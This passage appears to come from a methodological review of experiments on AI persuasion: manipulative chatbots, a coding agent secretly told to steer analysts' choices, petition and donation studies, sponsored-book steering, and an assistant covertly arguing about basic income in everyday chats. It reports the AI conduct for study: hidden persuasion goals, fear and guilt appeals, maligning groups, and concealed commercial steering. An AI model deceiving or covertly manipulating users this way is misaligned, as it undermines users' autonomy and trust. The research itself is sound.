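### Measured against one-sided cards

The cards gave six arguments for one side in the policy experiments. In the finance and health experiments, they gave three points for one option and three against the other. The odds ratios therefore measure only what a conversation adds to static persuasion.

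The comparison group affects which domain looks most dangerous. Akbulut and colleagues describe AI manipulation as highly effective in finance and least effective in health, and their odds ratios for strengthened beliefs support this, at 4.76 and 1.04. But the chatbot with manipulation instructions strengthened the beliefs of 49% of eligible participants in finance and 59% in health. The results for the cards differed more, at 17% in finance and 58% in health. The health cards were presented as reviews from a focus group, which the researchers acknowledge may have made them more convincing. Finance still ranks first for flipped beliefs, at 65%. An evaluator comparing domains needs the raw percentages as well as the ratios, and preferably a group that nobody tries to persuade.

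Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 tests, and in policy and health they were more likely to commit money. These tests combined the chatbot and card groups, so they show that people in India changed their beliefs or took the offered actions at different rates, but not that the chatbot affected them differently. Testing that would require comparing the gap between the chatbot and card groups across countries.

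### Manipulative techniques and success

The researchers had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a covert goal. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning a group of people. The rates were more than twice as high in conversations with simulated participants (64.5% and 22.3%), which is another reason to be careful with simulated users.

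In policy conversations, the instructions to manipulate more than tripled the number of manipulative responses but hardly increased the model's influence. Willingness to sign was 40% with the instructions and 39% without them, and donations were 15% either way. Because people were randomly assigned to a version, this is fairly strong evidence that the techniques added little in these conversations. In finance, however, the instructions strengthened more beliefs, and in health they both strengthened and flipped more beliefs. The researchers did not count techniques in those domains, so it isn't clear whether the techniques were responsible.

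Correlations within the policy conversations are harder to interpret. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief and behavior, while maligning a group and casting doubt on sources of information were correlated with more change in belief. Appeals to fear may put people off, or Gemini may have used them when a participant was already resisting. The counts are also uncertain in difficult cases. The judge model was 95% accurate on clear examples, but it matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include borderline ones.

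### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Of these experiments, Anthropic's trial, published in October 2026, had the most realistic task. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 people who work in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, a task like those they do professionally. The participants spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. Their client, a farming cooperative, subsidized an advice service for its members. The participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend either extending it to every farm or closing it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

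On the way to the recommendation, the analysts faced four decisions that had two defensible answers each. A diagram reproduced by Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- They could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs.
- They could adjust for differences between farms, or compare changes over time with difference-in-differences.
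- They could assess the service for all members or only for the farms that had enrolled.
- They could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

For each participant and each decision, one coin flip set which answer the agent would favor, and another set which final recommendation it would favor. The participants did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side, stay honest, not falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way, as the German site KIberblick describes in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

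On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The paper's main estimate, a gap of 72 percentage points, is roughly the same result expressed as a difference. If people choose option A 86% of the time when the agent favors A and 14% of the time when it favors B, the gap is 72 points.

This gap reflects the combined effect of two agents pushing in opposite directions. If analysts working alone would have split evenly, each agent moved them by 36 points. The design avoids the problem Akbulut and colleagues had with their cards, because neither side serves as the baseline, but it cannot show what analysts would have chosen without an agent.

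The effect on the final recommendation was much less certain. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend extending the service when the agent favored it, with a p-value of 0.069, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time if the agent's preference had no effect. Each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation, so the trial had far less data on recommendations. The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly, because an analyst who follows it on weighting and method may get an estimate above the board's threshold and base the recommendation on that. In an exploratory analysis, the sides that the coin had assigned on the four decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues did not set out to test this, and a prediction based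 on 50 people could easily do worse with new ones.

### The client, the pay and the late plan

The cooperative was fictional, so no farmer gained or lost anything from the recommendation. In an ordinary job, analysts have more reason to argue with an agent, because they know their field, expect questions from colleagues, and may have to defend the same choice a year later. Analysts with an hour to spend on an unfamiliar data set would probably follow the agent more often than they would at work.

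Paying people for good decisions could not have fixed this, because experimenters can reward accuracy only when a decision has a right answer, and they had chosen these decisions for not having one. A flat fee rewards people for finishing the task, and the fastest way to finish is usually to agree with the agent.

KIberblick also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register a plan publicly before collecting data so that they can't choose whichever analysis gives the most favorable results. Registering late weakens that protection for about a third of the sample. This could hardly account for a gap of 72 points, but it matters more for the 17-point result, where small choices about the analysis could move the p-value across the usual 0.05 threshold.

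### Whether following the agent is a mistake

Research on overreliance usually measures how often people accept wrong advice. That method doesn't work here, because both answers were defensible and the agent made an honest case for its own. It would not be unusual for a junior analyst to take the same suggestions from a senior colleague. The agent may also have improved the analyses overall. IT之家 reports serious errors of method or coding in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and median times of 90 and 65 minutes. If participants were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, some of that difference may reflect the people rather than the tool.

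The strongest evidence that convenience wasn't the only cause comes from people who had already taken a side. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. Some may have switched for good reasons, after hearing a better argument. But a coin flip decided which answer the agent argued for, and it would have argued just as hard for the other one, so its disagreement was not evidence about which answer was better.

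When the analysts had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They weren't necessarily deceiving themselves, since most people, when asked why they chose a method, would give reasons rather than name whoever suggested it. Still, an interview or questionnaire about their reasons would have missed most of the influence that the coin flips made obvious.

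The more serious worry is that a model could steer many analysts to the same method. Suppose 100 teams study the same program. If they choose their methods independently, their results will differ, and a reader can see that the answer depends on the method. If they all use a model that favors the same method, about 86 might choose it, based on this trial, and their agreement would look like confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus and suggest that agents present the best case for both sides or ask for the user's view first. Turner would have the agent state each such choice explicitly, so that the analyst can explain why it fits the question and how the alternative would change the conclusion.

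### When participants see through it

A choice that participants wrongly believe is real can replace a real one when researchers are testing whether someone will accept a small loss at that moment. The researchers avoid sending money to political groups because of a manipulative conversation, and no participant has to take a supplement. Whether this deception is acceptable is a separate question of research ethics.

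An invented charity or investment is a poor replacement for a real one when the decision depends on something only a real one has. A made-up charity has no reputation, so donors can rely only on its description and the conversation, which could make the chatbot more influential than it would be for a familiar charity. Participants also couldn't check anything outside the browser window, whereas an ordinary user who doubts a chatbot's claim about a fund can look it up. And an invented investment never pays out, so researchers can't learn whether people would regret their choice or stop listening to the chatbot.

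The method fails in a more interesting way when participants guess the truth. Someone who realizes that the charity is fake is making a hypothetical choice without telling the researchers. The symbols from Fitzgerald's equation show what this does to the result. Let q₁ be the share of people in the chatbot group who see through the deception, and q₀ the share in the control group. If these people answer as they would in a hypothetical choice, and are otherwise like everyone else, then:

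Measured effect = β₁ + q₁·β₃ + (q₁ − q₀)·β₂

As before, β₁ is the chatbot's effect on real choices, β₂ is the gap between hypothetical and real choices without the chatbot, and β₃ is the difference between the chatbot's hypothetical and real effects. If equal shares of both groups realize the stakes are invented, the last term is zero, and the measured effect lies between the real and hypothetical effects. For example, if a quarter of each group realizes this, a real effect of 10 points and a hypothetical effect of 20 would give a measured effect of 12.5.

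If the share of participants who realize that the stakes are invented differs between groups, the bias in levels no longer cancels out. Suppose that a chatbot raises the donation rate by 10 percentage points whether the money is real or hypothetical, but people are 40 points more likely to donate when it is hypothetical. If 30% of the chatbot group and 10% of the control group realize that the charity is fake, the measured effect is 10 + 0.2 × 40, or 18 points, which is nearly double the true effect.

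Studies of manipulation are quite likely to make some groups more suspicious than others, because a pushy chatbot gives people more reason than a set of cards to wonder what the study is about. In the financial scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, the participants who noticed a hidden motive had all talked to manipulative assistants, although they noticed the assistant's motive and not a false stake. Suspicious people also may not behave as they would in an ordinary hypothetical choice. Someone who guesses that the researchers are testing whether the chatbot can manipulate them might refuse to donate to prove that it can't, which would make the measured effect too small.

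The questionnaires that Akbulut and colleagues publish cover AI literacy, attitudes to AI and opinions of the chatbot, but not whether participants believed the non-profits were real. Such a question has to come before the researchers reveal the deception, because afterwards many people will say they suspected it all along. Even then, a participant who saw through the deception may keep quiet for fear of losing the bonus. A better check is to use an existing charity, process the donations for a randomly chosen part of the sample and tell those participants how to confirm the donations. If the chatbot has the same effect on them as on everyone else, suspicion probably isn't distorting the result much.

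## Experiments that record real signatures and donations

Researchers who use an existing petition or charity avoid the risk that participants will realize it is invented. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues let people sign real British petitions after talking to a chatbot, and also asked what they thought of the petitions. With both measures from the same conversations, an evaluator can check whether the chatbots that change opinions most also collect the most signatures, as they would have to for attitudes to serve as a surrogate outcome.

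### From the chat to the petition page

The petition study consists of two experiments, one from September 2025 with 8,000 participants and one from March 2026 with 9,950. About 3,200 people took part in both, so the study included 14,779 British adults in total. Each experiment used eight petitions from organizations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Liberty and the Woodland Trust, on subjects including nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs.

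The procedure had five steps:

1. Participants rated their support for one randomly chosen petition, and for the organization behind it, from 1 to 7.
2. They chatted with an AI model for two to ten turns, which took seven minutes on average. The model had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing that this was its aim. For about a fifth of participants, the control group, it discussed a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.
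3. They rated the petition and the organization again.
4. The survey asked whether they wished to sign. Anyone who said yes could go on to the petition page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization, and click the button to sign.
5. The researchers explained the purpose of the study.

The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed the fourth step. This matters because saying yes in the survey committed people to nothing, as did promising a donation in the chats that Wang and colleagues collected. The software passed names and addresses to the petition site without storing them, which protected participants' privacy but also meant that the researchers couldn't check for false addresses.

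### Signatures, donations and clicks

The table shows the difference between people who talked to a persuasive AI and people in the control group.

| Outcome | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Donated to the organization from their own bonus | +£0.08 | Not measured |
| Clicks in a task that raised money for it | +2.3 | Not measured |
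| Directed charity money to it and not elsewhere | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |

The March models collected more signatures, possibly because they followed strategies designed to get people to act. But much of the increase may come from newer models, different petitions or chance, because the effect on signing also rose, from about 12 points to 16, for a strategy used in both experiments, giving people facts about the issue.

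The extra £0.08 was 4.9% of the average participant's bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues had randomly set the bonus at £0.50, £1, £2 or £4. For the two larger amounts, which averaged £3, the effect was £0.12, or about 4%. The effect therefore persisted at somewhat higher stakes, which matters because the dictator games run by Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggested that people may not treat £1 as real money. The donations were a side effect, since the models' main task was to get a signature.

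The result for clicks is much weaker. Participants could click up to 100 times, and each click earned the organization £0.03, so 2.3 more clicks raised about 7 pence. The effect came partly from a child poverty petition sponsored by Save the Children, and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left that petition out. This isn't enough evidence to conclude that AI can get people to work for a cause.

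The effects on signing are large and hard to attribute to chance, but they reflect more than the model's skill at persuasion. People in the control group heard nothing about the petition before the survey offered it to them, so some people in the other groups may have signed simply because they knew what it was for. A short leaflet might have persuaded them too. A demand effect is also possible, because people who have just spent seven minutes hearing why they should sign may assume that the researchers want them to. Having to give a campaign group a real email address deters people only slightly more than having to tick a box. The researchers acknowledge that signing takes little effort and that they paid people to pay attention. Field experiments like that of Velez and colleagues can test whether people would have such conversations unpaid.

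### The best strategy for opinions and the best for signatures

On average, the persuasive conversations increased both petition signing and support for the petition. In March, support rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the versions of the AI with each other, with surprising results.

The September experiment had 15 versions, made by combining five models with three kinds of persuasive instruction. For each version, the researchers estimated an effect on support and an effect on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. The March experiment had eight versions, one for each strategy, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

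| Strategy in March 2026 | What the AI did | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| All strategies combined | Chose freely from the others | +23.7 points |
| Planning | Helped the person decide when, where and how to act | +21.2 points |
| Escalating commitment | Led the person from shared values to a specific pledge | +20.6 points |
| Emotion, self-image, regret, or the impact of one person's action | Each was a separate strategy | Between +16.2 and +20.6 points |
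| Information about the issue | Gave facts, evidence and expert findings | +16.2 points |

Giving information about the issue ranked last among the strategies for gaining signatures, but it was among the best for changing opinions. In September it had raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a set of randomly chosen persuasive instructions, yet the two had almost the same effect on signing (12 and 13 points, respectively).

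Participants' reports of how much they had learned fit this pattern. Across the 15 versions from September, these reports correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support and −0.15 with the effect on signing. The March figures were 0.85 and −0.16.

### What the two correlations can rule out

A correlation based on 15 points, or on eight, is very imprecise. A standard way to get a rough 95% interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation r into a number z whose uncertainty depends only on the number of points, n:

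z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For September, z is 0.05 and its standard error is 1/√12, or 0.29. Moving 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.52 to 0.62, which converts back to correlations of about −0.47 to 0.55. For March, z is 0.18 and its standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45, so the correlation interval is about −0.60 to 0.79. Pooling the two months gives a correlation interval of roughly −0.37 to 0.51.

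These results make a very strong relationship unlikely, but they are consistent with a moderate one in either direction. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats the points as independent, but the 15 September versions shared five models and three sets of instructions.

Noise in the estimated effects also pulls a correlation towards zero. If A is the share of the variation in attitude effects that is real, and B is the same share for signing effects, then approximately:

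Observed correlation = true correlation × √(A × B)

The March results allow an estimate of B. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the eight strategies differed in their effect on signing and got a test statistic of 22.42. If the strategies had all been equally effective, noise alone would have produced a value of about 7. Noise therefore accounts for roughly 7/22.42, or 31%, of the variation, and B is about 0.69. A is harder to estimate, but the attitude effects had a correlation of 0.85 with reported learning, which implies that A is at least 0.72 (0.85 squared). With these values, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as about 0.35 to 0.41. Noise weakens the correlation, but the small number of strategies is a bigger problem.

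Noise may have mattered more in September, when each version had only about 430 participants. The standard error of a signing rate in a group of that size can be as high as 2.4 percentage points, so two equally persuasive versions could easily differ by five points by chance.

A narrow range of effects makes the problem worse. Every version of the AI had the same basic instruction, to get a signature, and in March even the worst strategy raised signing by 16 points. The real differences between strategies were only a few points, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict. Including a chatbot that changed neither opinions nor behavior would have made the correlation clearly positive, because both of its effects would be near zero, well below those of the other strategies on signing and below most of them on support.

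The direct comparison of strategies is better evidence than the correlations. In March, information about the issue added 16 points to signing, against an average of 20 for the other seven strategies, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. In September, information did about as well as random instructions. The best strategy for changing opinions therefore seems to have no special advantage in collecting signatures. The evidence that it is worse comes only from the March experiment, in which the other strategies were designed to produce action.

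### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Hackenburg and colleagues found that versions of an AI rank differently by their effect on attitudes than by their effect on signing. This does not show that attitudes never predict action. People who support a petition are surely more likely to sign it than people who oppose it, and a correlation across versions of a chatbot has no bearing on that. Evaluators could also use attitudes to determine correctly whether a persuasive chatbot has any influence compared with a neutral one, which is the simplest question they can ask.

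The finding matters most to people who compare persuasive chatbots. If a company finds that a newer version of its model changes opinions less than the older one, it may call the newer version safer even though it leads to just as many signatures. Many earlier studies have made such comparisons, between long and short messages or between AI and human writers, but measured only attitudes.

O'Keefe's review of 317 studies found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether it was measured by attitudes, intentions or behavior, which seems to contradict the petition study. Both could be right, because the intervals around the two correlations are wide. The petition study's strategies may also differ in kind from those in the review, since some gave people reasons to agree with the petition while others helped people who already agreed to get round to signing.

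Comparing participants who already supported the petition with those who didn't supports this last explanation. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition, but it mostly affected signing among people who did. A check by the researchers suggests that the smaller effect on supporters' opinions isn't just because they had little room to move up the scale. Political scientists make a similar distinction between persuading people and mobilizing them.

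For example, suppose a chatbot raises one person's support for a petition on asylum seekers from 2 to 4 on the seven-point scale. This is a big change, but 4 is only the neutral midpoint and the person doesn't sign. Another person starts at 6 and stays there, but has never heard of the petition and signs when the chatbot explains how. Measuring opinions would detect influence only on the first person, and counting signatures would detect it only on the second. The two effects fall on different people even though attitudes matter for signing, since only the person with strong support signs.

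This split was an exploratory result. It also doesn't measure the bias in effects, because an opinion of a petition is not a hypothetical choice about signing it. If the split holds up, attitude studies will miss much of how a chatbot affects people who already agree with it. Those people are the main concern of a campaign trying to get its own voters to the polls.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

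In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes in three experiments and donations in a fourth. The attitude experiments compared AI models with five kinds of human persuader. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
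|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

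The AI's lead seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also cut checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

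In the petition study, filling conversations with facts did not increase signatures. Even so, in the Save the Children experiment, the AI's lead over people did not shrink when the outcome was an action. The AI increased donations from the £1 bonus by 14.7 points more than the canvassers did (interval 11.3 to 18.1). It persuaded more people to give and increased the average gift.

In the attitude experiments, the AI's task was to provide information about the issue. In the donation experiment, however, the researchers told it to explain what an individual gift would achieve, because that kind of information had worked well in the petition study. The experiment shows that an AI with a strategy suited to donations is better than canvassers at raising them, but not that the AI that is best at changing opinions would also be better.

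The AI's advantage over canvassers looks larger for donations than for attitudes. The AI was more than three times as effective at raising money (21.3 points against 6.6) and slightly less than twice as effective at changing opinions. But the interval for the canvassers' effect on donations runs from 1.5 to 11.6 points, and at the top of that range the AI would be less than twice as effective at raising money too. The canvassers may also have been at a disadvantage because they had to type their appeals to strangers and could not paste in prepared text.

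In follow-up surveys five to ten months after the attitude conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. Its effect on donations was not detectable after about four and a half months, but the estimate was too imprecise to show whether that effect had faded faster. If the AI's 14.7-point lead over canvassers had shrunk in the same proportion as the attitude effect, about 2 points would have remained, well within the donation follow-up's interval of −2.2 to 5.0.

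### A convincing adviser with no effect on donations

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. They promised to carry out any winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

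People rated the AI's advice as more convincing and of higher quality than human advice, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure, and they found the AI more rational and trustworthy. But the average donation was £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The table compares the AI's effect on donations in the three experiments, as a share of the money each person could give.

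| | AI's task | Money to divide | People compared | Effect on the share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Get a signature | £0.50 to £4 | About 6,400 and 1,600 | +4.9 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, Save the Children | Get a donation | £1 | 1,528 and 341 | +21.3 points |
| Maier and colleagues | Give advice | £97, if they won | 144 and 129 | −4.7 points |

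The AI's instructions are the most important difference. Maier and colleagues described the decision to ChatGPT, told it that a user would ask for advice, and asked it to stay on topic, but gave it no goal. The AI affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and almost never challenged it. Someone who hears that their plan is good has no reason to change it, however convincing the adviser is. When the AI suggested an amount, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the £35.9 that human advisers suggested, so there was also little reason for the two groups to differ.

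A small sample cannot explain the whole gap between these results. The difference between AI advice and no advice was −£4.6, with a t-value (the difference divided by its standard error) of −1.59. This implies a standard error of about £2.9 and a 95% interval from about −£10.3 to £1.1, or −10.6 to 1.1 points of the prize. An increase of 21.3 points, as in the Save the Children experiment, would have been more than £20, and this experiment would almost certainly have detected it. The data are good evidence that a chatbot without a goal does not have an effect that large.

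The experiment could easily have missed smaller effects. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about £8, roughly a 60% chance of detecting an increase as large as the one the canvassers achieved, and less than a 40% chance of detecting one as large as the 4.9 points in the petition study. Maier and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which measures how strongly the data favor no effect over some effect. When they compared AI advice with no advice, the data favored no effect by only 2.4 to 1, which they describe as weak evidence.

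The study's design may have made advice look less influential than it was. Advised participants stated a preliminary amount before the conversation, which may have made them reluctant to change it, while those without advice decided only once. An average can also stay the same while some people raise their donations and others lower them. Although £97 is far more than £1, participants would probably not win it. If the lottery had one winner, the prize was worth about 23 pence on average to each of the 423 people deciding.

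The results don't conflict, because a chatbot that tries to raise donations can do so, while one that is only asked for advice appears to leave the average about the same. The experiment by Maier and colleagues still suggests that ratings of how convincing an adviser is can be a poor guide to its influence, since the adviser people found much more convincing had no detectable extra effect on what they did with their money. Testing a model on its own can also mislead. When the researchers asked the AI to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, and an evaluator could have predicted from those answers that its advice would make people far more generous.

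### Choosing funds, books and clothes

Commercial steering is easier to test with real choices, because researchers can let participants keep what they choose. In the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot promoted either the better or the worse of two virtual index funds, and participants received the proceeds of their savings plan. Each fund charged two fees, and which fund was better depended on how much the person was investing. Without advice, 64% chose the better fund, so the chatbot's advice could either improve or worsen people's choices.

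The chatbot's advice misled even people who would probably have chosen well by themselves. For some participants, the investment they had made the fund with the lower management fee the better choice. Of these participants, 88% chose that fund without advice, compared with 48% when a chatbot argued for the other fund.

The money was real, but picking the wrong fund cost a participant less than 9 pence on average, given the fees and growth rates in the experiment. Someone moving their pension would have far more reason to check the arithmetic, though they would also face more complicated products.

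In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% |
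| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% |

Random choice would have given 20%, so a high position in the list had little effect and persuasion had a large one. The labels may have helped slightly. The 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant, but an interval calculated from the published standard errors runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1. The researchers also collected the labelled data a few weeks after the unlabelled data.

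Participants then chose between keeping the book and taking $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot genuinely convinced people, since people talked into a book they didn't want would have taken the cash more often. But most people in every group took the dollar, even though the books cost $7.40 on average. The choice of title was worth less than $1 to them, and a decision that people care about so little may be easy to change.

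After collecting the data, the researchers found that they could not deliver the e-books and paid participants the retail price instead. They had not known this during the experiment, so they had not deceived anyone, and the effect on behavior should be the same as if the books had arrived.

*The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) studied how chatbots affect real purchases. In a laboratory, 265 participants each had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. They used ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. People who used a chatbot spent more, and the steering version raised spending by over €1 on average. Amazon users rated the products no higher, although such ratings are a crude measure of quality.

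Zac and Gal report that participants who used a chatbot trusted it less than other participants trusted ordinary search, and found the task harder. An evaluator who had asked only about trust would have expected the chatbots to influence what people spent less than search did.

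## A field experiment in everyday chatbot use

The clothes shoppers and petition signers talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to. People ordinarily use a chatbot for their own tasks, such as planning a trip or fixing a spreadsheet, and may never raise the subject that a company or campaign wants to discuss. Velez and colleagues studied how much a chatbot can change opinions during this kind of everyday use by building their own assistant and having registered voters use it for about three months.

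### The assistant and its hidden instruction

The assistant offered most of the features people expect from ChatGPT or Claude, including web search, voice and file uploads. It ran on the model DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. People who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences, which made switching easier.

The researchers emailed 4.97 million voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the assistant for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, to get them used to it. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

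| Group | People | Assistant for the next eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income | About autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argued against the person's view of basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |

The assistant had a hidden instruction to add one or two sentences about basic income, where they fitted, to conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. It could do this at most once per conversation. Another AI model checked the replies, and if a closing paragraph about basic income seemed forced, the software deleted it before the user saw it. Supporters of basic income got arguments against it, opponents got arguments for it, and people with no view were randomly assigned to one or the other.

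The final survey asked three questions about basic income just before the chat and again just after it. The first set of answers measures the effect of the eight weeks of covert persuasion, and the second measures that of the overt conversation.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

| Unit | Covert, eight weeks (95% interval) | Overt, one conversation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
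| Points on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a yes-or-no version | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It is statistically significant on the researchers' preregistered one-sided test, which covers only movement towards the side the assistant argued, but its interval just touches zero. The researchers found no significant effect in any of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks. The difference between the covert and overt methods is much more certain, because the upper end of the covert interval is less than a quarter of the lower end of the overt one.

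Before the launch, Velez and colleagues had other paid participants argue about basic income with one of the two models. DeepSeek changed opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82, so a lack of persuasive ability can't explain the small covert effect.

In the third week, while people were still getting used to the assistant, the researchers also tested a covert instruction about social media. They paid everyone to discuss the subject with the assistant, which argued to half of the users that social media is good for mental health and gave the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations (0.095 to 0.240), five times the covert effect for basic income. Hidden persuasion can therefore work when researchers make sure that the subject comes up. However, the social media instruction was also stronger than the one on basic income, because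 it let the assistant make a full case instead of adding a sentence or two.

### Dividing by exposure

The 0.034 figure is an intention-to-treat effect, meaning the effect of being assigned to the covert assistant. It averages over everyone assigned to it, including people whose assistant never mentioned basic income. To interpret it, an evaluator needs to know the exposure, the share of people assigned to an influence who encounter it.

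Velez and colleagues expected exposure of nearly 100%, but after five weeks it was about a third. They then put an economics story at the top of each user's daily news digest, and a week later they added suggestions to the home page for conversations about economic and financial topics. Exposure rose to 60% by the end, a level that would have taken 11 more weeks to reach at the earlier pace. All three groups got the same changes, so the comparison between groups is still fair, but exposure would have been lower than 60% without the changes.

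If the hidden instruction had no effect on the 40% who never met the topic, the whole effect came from the other 60%:

Effect on people reached = intention-to-treat effect / exposure = 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057

That is still about a sixth of the overt effect of 0.36. Reaching everybody would have raised the covert effect by 0.023, about 7% of the gap between the two methods, so low exposure explains only a small part of the gap.

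The division is valid only if the instruction affected people solely through mentions of basic income. This is plausible, although the instruction might also have influenced the assistant's other answers about taxes or welfare. The division also requires that the comparison groups' assistants never discussed basic income. If some did, the right divisor is the difference in exposure between the groups.

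Velez and colleagues use that difference in their own calculation, with a stricter definition of exposure. They count people as exposed only if the assistant argued the assigned side in at least one conversation, because some mentions were too hedged to count as arguments. Among people who took the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share exposed by 51 percentage points. Dividing the difference by 0.51 gives an effect of 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136. Even the top of that interval is less than two-fifths of the overt effect.

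### The rest of the gap

One likely reason is that the covert mentions were short. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. If influence were proportional to word count, one covert mention would shift opinions by 0.36 × 54/212, or about 0.09 standard deviations, which is close to the estimates for people the assistant reached.

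But people often got more than one mention. The covert group averaged about 1.2 persuasive conversations per person, and 44% of people had at least one, so those people averaged about 2.7 each. If each mention had added 0.09, their opinions would have shifted by about 0.25. Either the effects of repeated mentions didn't accumulate, or the effect of the early ones had worn off, or a sentence in a conversation about a tax return persuades less than the same sentence in an argument about basic income.

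The researchers tested whether more mentions had more effect. They replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the assistant. The third of people with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The covert effect was no larger for people with more predicted openings, changing by −0.003 per standard deviation (interval −0.045 to 0.038).

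This test is too weak to show that extra mentions make no difference. If every persuasive conversation contributed equally to the total effect of 0.034, each would add about 0.028. The top third would then be only 0.03 ahead of the bottom third, or very roughly 0.014 per standard deviation, which is well inside the interval.

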